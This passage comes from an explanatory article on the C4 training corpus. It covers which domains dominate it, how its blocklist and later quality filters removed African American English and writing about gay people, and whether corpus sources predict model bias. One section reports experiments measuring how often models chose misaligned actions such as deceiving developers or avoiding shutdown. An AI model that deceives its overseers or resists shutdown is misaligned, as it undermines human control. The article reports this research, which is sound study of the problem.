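Other corpora draw much more heavily on a few sources. In *RefinedGAW*, the corpus of German academic websites, half of the tokens from ordinary web pages came from 37 hosts (a host is a full network name, so one university may have several). The largest host supplied 9.3 percent of those tokens from 0.09 percent of the documents. *What's In My Big Data?* found that the scientific archive arxiv.org accounts for more than 12 percent of the documents in RedPajama, an open corpus modeled on LLaMA's training data. A list of the top few sources would be quite informative about either corpus.

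Google Patents and Wikipedia together hold 0.65 percent of C4's tokens, but such a list makes it easy to exaggerate their importance. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes C4 as heavily skewed toward Wikipedia, patents and American news. The two sites may still be overrepresented relative to the English-language web, but nobody has measured their share of it.

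*Organize the Web* (2025) concluded that website names are too fine-grained to describe a web corpus. In a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, 18,500 domain names had more than a thousand documents each, while 14.7 million had fewer. The researchers instead sorted pages into a few dozen categories, which is few enough for a person to take in, but the categories don't show who published each page.

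### What a domain says about viewpoint

A list of domains does support some conclusions about viewpoint. It shows that C4 contained text from RT, but less than from *The New York Times*. It also gives some idea of the kinds of writing that dominate among the largest sources, which are mostly formal and edited. If a site with millions of users is missing or nearly so, a model trained on C4 had little chance to learn how people write there.

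Inferring opinions from a domain works best when one organization controls everything on the site. The SEC's website contains mostly what the SEC and the companies it regulates put there. Even then, the list of domains identifies only the publisher, and finding out what the pages say requires reading a sample. Domains can differ measurably, as Dodge and colleagues found when they compared the sentiment of words near mentions of Arabs and Jews in articles from *The New York Times* and Al Jazeera.

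The inference fails for sites with many authors. Wikipedia has many editors, and Scribd's users upload everything from sermons to repair manuals, so neither site has a viewpoint the way a columnist does. Newspapers are less extreme cases, but they print letters, guest columns and agency reports, and they quote people their editors strongly disagree with.

The *Post*'s ranking by domain can place very different sources almost side by side. Willison's blog, which has 189,767 tokens, consists mainly of one programmer's writing. The discussion forum of zettelkasten.de, which Tietze found in 106,350th place with about 190,000 tokens, consists mainly of conversations among many people about taking notes.

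Counting by website can also understate how much text came from a source that many sites reprint. Deduplication left each reprinted passage under a single site, so a press agency whose articles ran in dozens of newspapers might not appear on the list at all.

### Why this is not ChatGPT's training list

The *Post* reporters said that OpenAI had declined to share any information about the data behind ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models known to have used C4, such as T5 and the first LLaMA, came from other companies. Readers understandably concluded that the article showed ChatGPT's sources, because its title was "Inside the secret list of websites that make AI like ChatGPT sound smart".

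OpenAI did publish an outline of the data for GPT-3, an earlier model. As Dodge and colleagues summarize it, about 60 percent of the training mix was filtered text from 41 monthly Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2016 and 2019. Another 22 percent came from WebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the rest came from Wikipedia and two collections of books. OpenAI filtered the crawled pages by how closely they resembled text from its other collections, whereas C4 used rules about punctuation and banned words.

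The *Post*'s reporters thought it "safe to say that something akin to C4 was part of GPT-3". That seems right, since both started from Common Crawl, but each site's share of the text could differ a lot. *The New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles, gives figures for its own site in the *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026). Its pages make up 1.23 percent of the sources in OpenWebText2, a public re-creation of WebText2, but less than 0.05 percent of the pages in C4.

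According to the complaint, OpenAI also gave WebText2 a weight of 22 percent in training, though it had less than 4 percent of the tokens. If OpenWebText2 is an accurate re-creation and the newspaper's pages are of average length, the *Times* supplied about 2,700 of every million tokens that GPT-3 trained on through WebText2 alone, compared with 600 per million in C4. These numbers come from a litigant, and OpenWebText2 is only an approximation, but the figures still show how far a site's weight can change between two collections drawn from the public web. The complaint says OpenAI "has not released much information" about GPT-4.

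A site's presence in a crawl doesn't prove that a model was trained on its text. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reported Russian-aligned propaganda in recent Common Crawl releases. Its researchers also gave Meta's large language model Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a known article to see whether it would produce the rest. In some cases the model reproduced the propaganda almost word for word, which is much stronger evidence of training on a text than its publisher's presence in a public archive.

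## Whose writing did C4's filters remove?

A ranking of C4's domains counts only the pages that passed Google's filters. The blocklist alone removed about 30 million pages containing 42 billion tokens. Dodge and colleagues estimate that it removed 42 percent of the pages in African American English but only 6.2 percent of those in what they call White-aligned English. Even so, the blocklist probably explains little of the scarcity of African American English in C4, because there was hardly any to remove. The quality filters that later developers trained on examples of good writing may have had a larger effect.

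### One word removes a page

Google borrowed its blocklist from Shutterstock, which used it to filter search suggestions. According to Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), staff choose entries by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They call the result subjective and invite anyone to add to it. This method is reasonable for a search box, where a bad entry only deprives a customer of one suggestion.

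Google's engineers deleted any page that contained even one word from a list of banned words. The list includes "sex" as well as "porn" and several slurs, so they would have deleted a hospital's guide to newborn care that mentioned the baby's sex once. Google also built T5's vocabulary from the filtered text, so the vocabulary has no entry for "sex" and the software splits the word into "s" and "ex".

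### What the removed pages were about

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed documents and used the k-means algorithm to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. They gave more weight to words that were frequent in a document but rare in others.

Only 16 of the clusters were largely sexual, and they held 31 percent of the documents. Others were about science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. If the sample is typical, about 9 million of the roughly 30 million removed documents were in largely sexual clusters.

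Some of those 21 million documents were harmful, since some clusters consisted of hate speech. The clusters are also crude, so a pornographic story about gamers could land in the gaming cluster and a sex-education leaflet in a sexual one. Dodge and colleagues add that even human readers would not fully agree on which documents were inappropriate. The 31 percent is therefore a rough estimate of how often the blocklist removed what it was meant to remove, but it is hard to call that rate a success.

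### Pages that mention gay people

The same researchers searched for 22 groups of identity terms, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and measured how strongly each went with removal. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would coincide by chance:

PMI = log₂ [ P(term and removal) / (P(term) × P(removal)) ]

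Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages, the blocklist removes 80 of them, and 50 pages contain a certain term. If the term were unrelated to removal, the blocklist would remove about 4 of those 50. If it removes 20, the ratio of actual to expected removals is 5, and the PMI, which is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, is about 2.3. A PMI of zero means no association.

PMI doesn't measure how much text the blocklist removes. Suppose a more common term appears on 400 of the 1,000 pages, and the blocklist removes 40 of them, where chance would predict 32. The PMI is only about 0.3, but the blocklist has removed twice as many pages with this term as with the rarer one. A high PMI also doesn't show that the term itself triggered the removal, because another word on the page may have done so.

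The terms most associated with removal were "lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual". Racial and ethnic terms had weaker associations, but the search patterns may partly explain this. A search for "black" or "white" also finds pages about paint colors and kitchen appliances, which would dilute any effect on pages about race.

Pornography sites often use the words "lesbian" and "gay", so some association between these words and removal by the blocklist was to be expected. To see what else the blocklist had removed, Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 documents, apparently 50 for each word. They judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" documents and 36 percent of the "gay" ones to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

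That is 11 documents for "lesbian" and 18 for "gay". The samples are small, so a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 13 to 35 percent for "lesbian" and from 24 to 50 percent for "gay", and the difference between the two words could easily be chance. By the blocklist makers' standards, most of these removals were probably correct, but the list still removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people.

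### Removal by dialect

Nobody knows who wrote most of C4, so Dodge and colleagues looked at dialect instead. They used a classifier that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built in 2016 from 60 million tweets with known locations. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor used those locations and US census data on race and ethnicity to link words to groups. The classifier estimates how closely a text's wording resembles each of four categories, and Dodge and colleagues assigned each document to the most probable one.

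| Category | Share that the blocklist removed | Share of final C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |

These categories describe a document's wording, not its author's race. A Black journalist's article in standard English would almost certainly count as White-aligned, so the table does not show that white people wrote 97.8 percent of C4. The removal rates are approximate, since they average about 6.3 percent, while the document counts imply that the blocklist removed 7.6 percent overall.

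One reason for the gap is that the same word can be an insult from one speaker and friendly from another. The list includes a spelling of a racial slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and a filter that matches words treats both uses the same.

A bigger problem is that the classifier was trained on tweets, which differ from web pages. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) checked its results on C4 by having three native speakers of African American English who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics judge 1,054 texts. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7 percent of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 percent of those to which it gave 0.9 or more.

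The classifier did worse when it was more confident. Many of its mistakes were lists of search terms and rappers' names, such as Lil Wayne. It had learned from Twitter that people who write in African American English also write about hip-hop, but this association was less reliable on pages of song downloads. The annotators also found Hawaiian Creole that could be mistaken for African American English. Of the texts in the final C4 that had features of African American English, they thought 51 percent were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to have a human author, and some of the rest were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect.

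The 42 percent is therefore a removal rate for pages that the classifier labeled African American English, and many of those pages were something else. The rate for real African American English could be higher or lower. Deas and colleagues found some independent support for a real effect using a second program, which looks for 17 grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". All 17 were less frequent after the blocklist was applied. The blocklist also changed which features were most common. It cut sentences like "he running" especially heavily, so it may have affected some groups of speakers more than others.

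Deas and colleagues also found evidence in the blocklist's favor. Their annotators judged more of the text to be inappropriate or stereotyped in the version without the blocklist. In the final version, they still judged 28.9 percent of the texts inappropriate for a language model to generate, often because the writer had evaded the blocklist with asterisks or a misspelling. These judgments are unreliable, though, because agreement between annotators was slight on what was inappropriate (a kappa of 0.188) and no better than chance on what was a stereotype.

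### How much of the absence the blocklist explains

The blocklist's 42 percent removal rate does not show that it is the reason C4 has so little African American English.

Final C4 has about 256,000 documents in the African American English category, or 0.07 percent of its 365 million documents. If those are the 58 percent that survived the blocklist, there were about 440,000 before it, or 0.11 percent of the 395 million documents in the larger version. Deas and colleagues counted both versions directly and got nearly the same result, with 447,032 documents before the blocklist (0.11 percent) and 280,604 after. Their counts imply a removal rate of 37 percent rather than 42. Without the blocklist, African American English would have made up about 11 documents in 10,000 instead of about 7.

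How much of the shortfall the blocklist explains depends on the expected share of African American English. Black Americans are about an eighth of the US population, but many do not speak the dialect, and those who do often write in standard English online. If a representative corpus would have 1 percent, C4 falls short by 0.93 percentage points, and the blocklist accounts for 0.04 of those points, or about 4 percent of the gap. The blocklist would account for half of the gap only if the expected share were as low as 0.15 percent.

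If the figure is any higher, most of the African American English missing from C4 was already missing before the blocklist ran. The crawl, which misses most of Facebook and favors well-linked sites, probably missed some of it, and C4's other filters probably removed more. Deas and colleagues found that language-identification software tends to give African American English lower scores for being English, and C4 kept only pages that scored at least 0.99. They suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters, because natural conversation in the dialect rarely appears online in writing. Nobody has measured how much was lost at each stage.

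Adding more African American English to C4 would not necessarily help its speakers. In the version made without the blocklist, nearly 15 percent of the documents labeled African American English share a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, compared with 12 percent in final C4. A model trained on more of this text would learn a good deal about rap but less about everyday speech, such as how people talk to a doctor. Deas and colleagues also warn that developers could violate privacy by collecting such text without its writers' consent.

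### Filters that learn from good writing

Several later corpora dropped the blocklist, but their developers still had to choose among billions of pages. Many used a quality filter trained on examples, so they did not have to write a definition of quality. They collected text widely considered good, trained a classifier to tell it from random web pages, and kept the pages that the classifier scored as more like the good text.

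OpenAI filtered the web pages for GPT-3 in this way. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description. Their good examples came from Wikipedia, a large set of books, and a public re-creation of the pages that Reddit users had linked to. They used it to score 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high school newspapers. The newspapers are all amateur work on similar subjects, and each has a known ZIP code, so the researchers could compare scores with census data.

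Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools and from areas that were wealthier, better educated and more urban. Each effect was modest when the researchers held the others constant. The average score rose by one percentage point with any one of the following:

- a doubling of local home values
- a school four times as large
- a county with 14 percentage points more of its population in urban areas
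- a ZIP code with 17 percentage points more college graduates

The model predicts a combined gap of about 11 points between a school in an entirely urban county and one in an entirely rural county if homes near the urban school cost four times as much and 60 percent of adults there have degrees instead of 20. But all the factors together explain only 14 percent of the variation between schools, so many rural papers outscore urban ones.

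Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the scores of reliable and unreliable news outlets. In essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's grade did. The filter had learned to recognize the topics and style of professional writing, which is useful for removing spam but a poor guide to whether a page is true or well argued.

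In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tried the same approach on the wider web. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to work out each owner's interests, occupation and country, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. Six of the filters measured quality. The other four identified English, and one of these was the program Google used for C4.

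The quality classifiers again filtered largely by topic. Discarding the tenth of pages that scored lowest on a GPT-3-style filter removed a third of the pages by home inspectors and about a quarter of those by real estate agents. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth retained 38 percent of the pages by news correspondents. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, but the relationship was weak.

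The researchers had predicted that the filters would favor organizations, which can pay editors, but nearly all the filters favored individuals, partly because of product listings and repetitive company pages. The researchers also expected a country's wealth to be related to its scores, but found no significant relationship.

Location mattered most for the language filters. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some of the rejected pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but full of local names. The program C4 used also scored Asian pages lower, even after the researchers accounted for topic and length. A corpus like C4 may therefore be less likely to include a Taipei shopkeeper's web page if only half of it is in English.

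### The classifiers behind current corpora

Since 2024 many developers have followed the method behind FineWeb-Edu, a corpus selected from FineWeb for its educational value. As *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a large language model scores a sample of pages for educational value. The developers then train a much smaller model to predict those scores, run it on the whole corpus, and keep every page that scores above a cutoff.

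The case for filtering is strong. According to Idahl and colleagues, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu needs about one-eighth as many tokens to match one trained on the next-best open dataset on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Filtering also helps outside English. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) found that further training of a 7-billion-parameter model consistently gave better results with filtered Romanian web text than with unfiltered text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that raw text can give better results if training goes on long enough, but most developers have to pay for computing and want to finish sooner.

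FineWeb-Edu's filter leaves almost no African American English. Deas and colleagues estimate that the dialect makes up about 0.03 percent of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtyfold drop. C4's blocklist lowered the share by about a third. The dialect classifier makes errors that affect all of these figures, and much of the text it flagged that FineWeb-Edu left out was probably lists of rappers' names. Still, FineWeb-Edu's filter, which has no list of banned words, seems to have had a far larger effect on this dialect than the C4 blocklist that drew the criticism.

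Developers who rely on benchmark scores are unlikely to notice that a dialect is missing. MMLU consists of exam questions, so training on educational pages prepares a model well for it, and removing a dialect that the test does not contain would hardly affect scores. The filter also favors history and science over entertainment, business and travel.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters on web text, and 13 gave lower average scores to African American English than to White-aligned English. Two of the three exceptions were trained on Wikipedia. But the researchers chose test pages whose dialect the tweet-trained classifier had identified with at least 80 percent confidence. In C4, their annotators had confirmed the classifier's label for fewer than a third of such pages, so some of the 13 filters may have been rejecting junk.

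A quality filter doesn't reliably remove harmful text either. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a classifier trained on Wikipedia removed 15 percent of all sentences but only 6.5 percent of the harmful ones, perhaps because many harmful sentences are grammatical and on topics that Wikipedia covers. The study also tested rule-based and classifier-based filters designed to remove harmful text. Among the groups it tracked, these filters most affected text about women.

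*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) suggests why filters can improve a model and still have odd preferences. It found that the benefit comes from discarding the worst text, and that the text a filter keeps does not much resemble the examples of good writing used to train it. One classifier, trained on a set of questions and answers, favored short passages. Gururangan and colleagues had found the reverse in their GPT-3-style filter, where doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points. Neither preference has much to do with quality. If most of the benefit comes from discarding the worst text, a developer could perhaps set a lower cutoff and keep more unusual writing with little harm to the model, although the best cutoff depends on how much computing power the developer has.

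Idahl and colleagues propose replacing the single score with 18 separate labels, including reasoning, commercial bias, safety and the presence of personal information. A developer could then discard advertising without discarding travel writing. They have released labels for more than three billion documents, so the method is practical at this scale. Two of the labels cover the regions and countries a page is about, but none records its dialect or who wrote it.

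## Do a corpus's sources predict a model's biases?

A corpus's sources predict a model's biases only loosely. Experiments show that changing even about 1 percent of the training text can change the views a model expresses. But the effect depends on details that a list of websites omits, such as what the pages say about a given subject, when they appear in training, and what post-training follows. In one experiment, researchers added stories about badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining text, and the finished model behaved better than one trained without them.

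Someone who sees Breitbart in C4 and concludes that a model trained on it will lean right makes four assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Assumption | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The source's text leans a certain way | A sample of its pages that someone has read or classified |
| There is enough of it to matter | Token counts, plus any repeats or extra weight in training |
| The model learns the slant | Models trained on different text but otherwise alike |
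| The slant survives post-training | The same comparison after identical post-training |

Anyone can check the first two for C4, because the text is public. Checking the others requires training models, which is expensive, so researchers often compare a finished model with its corpus instead.

### Slant and share

Even a source's slant and share are hard to judge from a list of domains. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for text that the Chinese state had written or promoted in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl. They compared the corpus with about 730,000 known articles, most of them newspaper articles scripted by the government. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long runs of words with those articles. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government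 or news domain, so removing those domains would have left most of this text in the corpus.

The share also varies with the subject. Among documents that mentioned particular Chinese leaders or political institutions, between 3 and 24 percent matched. Documents about soccer and the weather matched at about the overall rate. A model's answer about Xi Jinping presumably depends more on text about Xi than on text about soccer. A source can therefore matter much more on one subject than its share of the whole corpus suggests.

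Language also matters. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supply a substantial share of the FineWeb corpora's text in several languages with little presence online, up to 17.8 percent for Uyghur. C4 is in English, where a single government's outlets compete with far more text from other sources.

### The test on C4

Dodge and colleagues tested whether a model's bias about ethnic groups matched the text in C4. They used UnifiedQA, a version of T5 that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions.

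A script from an earlier study generated 294,000 questions about 15 ethnicities. Each question describes two people and asks something about them that the description doesn't answer. For example, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman are taking classes together, and the model must choose which of them was a bad driver. A matching question asks about a good quality instead. A group scores a point when the model picks it for the good quality or picks the other group for the bad one, so every group would score about 50 percent with an unbiased model.

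"Jewish" scored highest, at 67.1 percent, and "African" lowest, at 36.6 percent, just below "Arab" at 37.0 percent. Dodge and colleagues compared "Jewish" with "Arab" rather than "African" because "African" also appears inside "African-American", which makes it harder to search for.

They then found the paragraphs in C4 that contained "Jewish" or "Arab" and counted the positive and negative words in them. Their main word list came from SocialSent, a set of lists that record how different Reddit communities use words. With that list, they counted 3.4 million positive or negative words near "Jewish" and 1.2 million near "Arab".

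| Text | Word list | Positive near "Jewish" | Positive near "Arab" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | SocialSent | 73.2% | 65.7% | 7.5 |
| All of C4 | VADER, a general-purpose list | – | – | 2.0 |
| All of C4 | Words from the test questions | – | – | 1.4 |
| *New York Times* pages in C4 | SocialSent | 74.0% | 69.5% | 4.5 |
| Al Jazeera pages in C4 | SocialSent | 42.5% | 42.8% | −0.3 |

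The model and the corpus both favor "Jewish" over "Arab" with all three word lists. This is a correlation, and Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link. They compared only two groups, so the model and the corpus would have agreed half the time by chance. Comparing all 15 groups would have been a much stronger test. The size of the gap between the two groups also depends heavily on the word list, and the list built from the test's own questions gives the smallest gap.

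The method also counts words in a paragraph without checking what they describe. A sympathetic report about civilians killed in an Arab city would be full of negative words, all of which would count against "Arab". C4's pages date mostly from 2011 to 2019, when there were wars in Syria, Iraq, Yemen and Libya, so such reports could explain much of the gap. A model might still learn a prejudice from them even if their writers were not prejudiced.

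The Al Jazeera figures fit this explanation. Words near both terms were about 30 points less positive than in the *Times*, probably because Al Jazeera reports a great deal on conflict. The sample is also small, with as few as 1,600 positive and negative words for "Jewish", so the true gap could be around three points in either direction. Dodge and colleagues suggest that developers might reduce bias by choosing domains carefully, but doubt that this would work for many biases at once. Adding more Al Jazeera to C4 might narrow the gap between the two groups, but it would also add a lot of negative text about both.

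UnifiedQA was trained further after its pretraining on C4, and some of its bias may have come from that later training. Testing this would require a version of the model pretrained on a different corpus.

### Political text and political answers

Research on political leaning has compared more corpora and more models. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from four pretraining corpora, including the Pile, and used language models to label their politics. About 5 percent of the documents took a side. Among those, there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The true ratios may be higher, because the labeling missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

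To compare the corpora with the models trained on them, the researchers then measured how often documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as more social welfare and tighter limits on migration. They asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. Each model answered each statement 2,160 times, in 72 wordings. Across the eight policies, the correlation between a model's answers and its training text averaged 0.88, where 1 is the maximum.

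That number is weaker evidence than it seems, because the four pretraining corpora correlate with one another even more strongly, at 0.96 on average. A model's answers would therefore probably correlate well with a corpus it wasn't trained on. Each correlation is also based on only eight data points, and the one between the Pile and Pythia, the model trained on it, was not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues call their results associative and say the results do not establish that changing the data would change the models.

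As one check, they ignored the text of three of the corpora and counted news articles by the outlet's known leaning. The imbalance ran in the same direction. A list of news sites can therefore indicate, at least roughly, which way a corpus's news coverage leans.

C4's political leaning varies by topic, so a single left-right score for the corpus would hide real differences. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 politically sensitive topics in C4 and found strong progressive leanings on subjects such as abortion and LGBTQ rights, but a fairly even balance on economic topics.

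### Training on partisan text

To show that text causes a bias, researchers must change the text and hold everything else constant. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did this with two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and from Reddit, making six collections of similar size. They continued pretraining a separate copy of each model on each collection, then gave the models the political compass test, which uses 62 statements to place people on an economic scale and a social scale, each from −10 to 10.

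Training on partisan text generally moved the models toward that text's political leaning, left or right. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, or from mildly conservative to mildly liberal. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social scale and news text moved it by 0.64. Training for longer, or on more partisan text, did not move it to the extremes.

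Feng and colleagues also trained RoBERTa and four partisan versions of it to detect hate speech and misinformation. On one hate-speech dataset, all five had nearly the same overall accuracy, between 88.3 and 88.8 percent, but they made different mistakes. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people, while the right-leaning Reddit version scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning Reddit version did best and the left-leaning Reddit version did worst.

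The pattern has exceptions. Feng and colleagues write that right-leaning models tend to detect hate speech against men better, but their right-leaning Reddit model scored lowest of the four in that category. The results for misinformation were more consistent. Left-leaning models were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with outlets such as CNN, and right-leaning models did the opposite.

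This experiment shows that partisan text can change a model, but it doesn't show how much a small amount matters. The text in each partisan collection all leaned the same way, and it came last in the model's training. In C4, Breitbart's tiny share is mixed in with the rest of the corpus.

Waight and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a larger model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and controlled for subject matter. They continued pretraining it on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

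- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date
- random Chinese web pages that were in neither of the other sets

Every version then had standard post-training in English. The version trained on 6,400 scripted articles answered questions in Chinese more favorably to China's government than the original model did almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets also made answers more favorable, but by less. The researchers also asked each version trained on 64,000 documents whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on random web pages answered yes, as the original model had. The version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy, and the one trained on unscripted state news answered that its system is a hybrid.

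Two sets of articles from state-controlled media, on the same topics and dates, had different effects, so knowing who controlled the publisher would not have been enough to predict the result.

### Different pretraining, same post-training

Continuing to train an existing model is a substitute for training one from scratch on different text, and it takes less compute. Two 2026 studies did train models from scratch on different text, then gave each version the same post-training. They studied how the models behave as AI assistants rather than their politics, but they provide unusually direct evidence about which effects of the original training text remain after post-training.

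In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The remaining two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding a shutdown.

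Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. The rate was 31 percent without the discussion of AI, 51 percent with bad examples added, and 9 percent with good examples added. On questions that the synthetic documents did not cover, the good examples still greatly reduced misaligned choices, but the bad examples made no difference.

After post-training, the model with good examples still did much better than the ordinary model. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. But the model with bad examples now also did better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behavior early on may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. If so, someone who knew exactly what text a model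 was trained on could still be wrong about whether that text made the final model better or worse.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested the effect of when a model sees certain text during pretraining. They wrote a list of principles and had a language model write first-person comments based on them for about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. The comments made up 0.55 percent of the training text. One 3-billion-parameter model saw them throughout pretraining, while another learned from the same text but saw the comments only near the end.

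In moral dilemmas, the early version put truthfulness and justice first, while the late version favored learning and creativity, as did models that had never been trained on the comments. The early version also chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often. A third model, trained on the comments both early and late, had much the same values as the early one, so training on them early mattered more than training on them twice.

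The comments led to an improvement on risky choices only when the post-training conversations expressed the same character. When Minder and colleagues used ordinary answers to the same prompts instead, the early version had no comparable advantage.

The two studies' results differ on timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining. Minder and colleagues found that comments added late helped models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers but hardly affected the models' values. The studies used different documents and tests, so it's hard to say which result is more general. Both used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. When Minder and colleagues moved to a larger model and more text, the advantage of adding comments early grew from about 4 points to 19 on risky choices, so small experiments may underestimate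 these effects.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reviews related research and also concludes that how developers introduce data matters, not only how much they introduce. A list of domains and token counts usually leaves out the order in which the model processed the text.

### What post-training changes

Before post-training, a model may not have one political leaning to measure. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training by having each version continue the same 84 openings. The earlier version completed a sentence on abortion access with "a right, not a privilege", and one on Medicare for All with a prediction that it would be a disaster. It continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as if the foundation were writing. The model had learned many viewpoints from its corpus, and the prompt determined which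 one it produced.

The post-trained version gave balanced summaries on every political prompt. To see what had changed inside the model, Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in its internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. The model's activity on the 84 prompts spanned a range of 1.75 along that direction before post-training and about 0.40 afterwards. The 1.75 is hard to interpret, because Tam found the direction in the post-trained version. The direction was still there after post-training, and pushing the model along it could still produce partisan text, so post-training had mostly suppressed the partisanship rather than erased it.

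*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that the internal directions associated with character traits form early in pretraining, and that researchers can still use them to steer a model after post-training.

Tam's results also suggest why measurements of political bias differ. Many studies that find a left-leaning bias make the model agree or disagree with a statement, which rules out a balanced answer. The same model might lean left on a questionnaire and give both sides in a conversation. A claim that a corpus made a model biased should therefore specify whether the bias was measured by questionnaire or in conversation.

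Post-training data can have its own political slant. Ceron and colleagues found 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the instruction data for Olmo 3, compared with 1.77 in its main pretraining corpus. A ranking of websites would not cover the instruction data. But the model already leaned the same way on most policies before post-training, so the instruction data cannot be the only cause.

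Outsiders usually see only the finished version of a commercial model. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a company's home region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, and that these influences are hard to separate.

### Tracing an output to training text

Researchers can also start with a model's output and look for its possible sources in the training data. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's Olmo models. It finds long passages in the training data that match the model's answer word for word and shows the documents that contain them. This works only when the training data is available to search.

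A match shows only that the model could have learned those words from that document. The same phrase may appear in thousands of others, so the model might have given the same answer without it. A bias can also exist without any matching text. For example, UnifiedQA could have learned to associate Arabs with bad qualities from many paragraphs about war that never mention driving.

Influence functions estimate cause more directly. They approximate how much more likely an output would become if a given document counted slightly more in training:

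influence ≈ ∇log p(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(document)

Each ∇ term is a list with one number per parameter that shows how a small change to that parameter would affect the probability of the output or of the document. H describes how the model's training error curves as the parameters change, and its inverse gives more weight to parameters that can change without raising the error much. A positive result means that training on the document makes the output more likely. The document and the output don't need to share any words, so the method can find documents that make the same point in different words.

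The calculation is only an estimate. In a model with billions of parameters, H is far too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes a small change to a model that has finished learning. The definitive test is to retrain the model without the document, but this takes too much compute to do for more than a few documents.

Researchers studying commercial models have to work from the outputs alone. Waight and colleagues gave several models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3 and 10 percent of the phrases. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete them at substantially higher rates. These completions are good evidence that the models were trained on the phrases, but they do not identify the websites the phrases came from or show that the phrases changed the opinions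 the models express.

The evidence on opinions in commercial models is indirect. When Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about Chinese politics in both languages, human judges found the Chinese answer more favorable to China's government in 75.3 percent of comparisons. This would be expected if state media had influenced the model, and the Llama experiment shows that such influence is possible. But Chinese speakers may also write more favorably about China for other reasons, and nobody outside OpenAI can check by retraining GPT-3.5 without the state media.

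### What a source list can support

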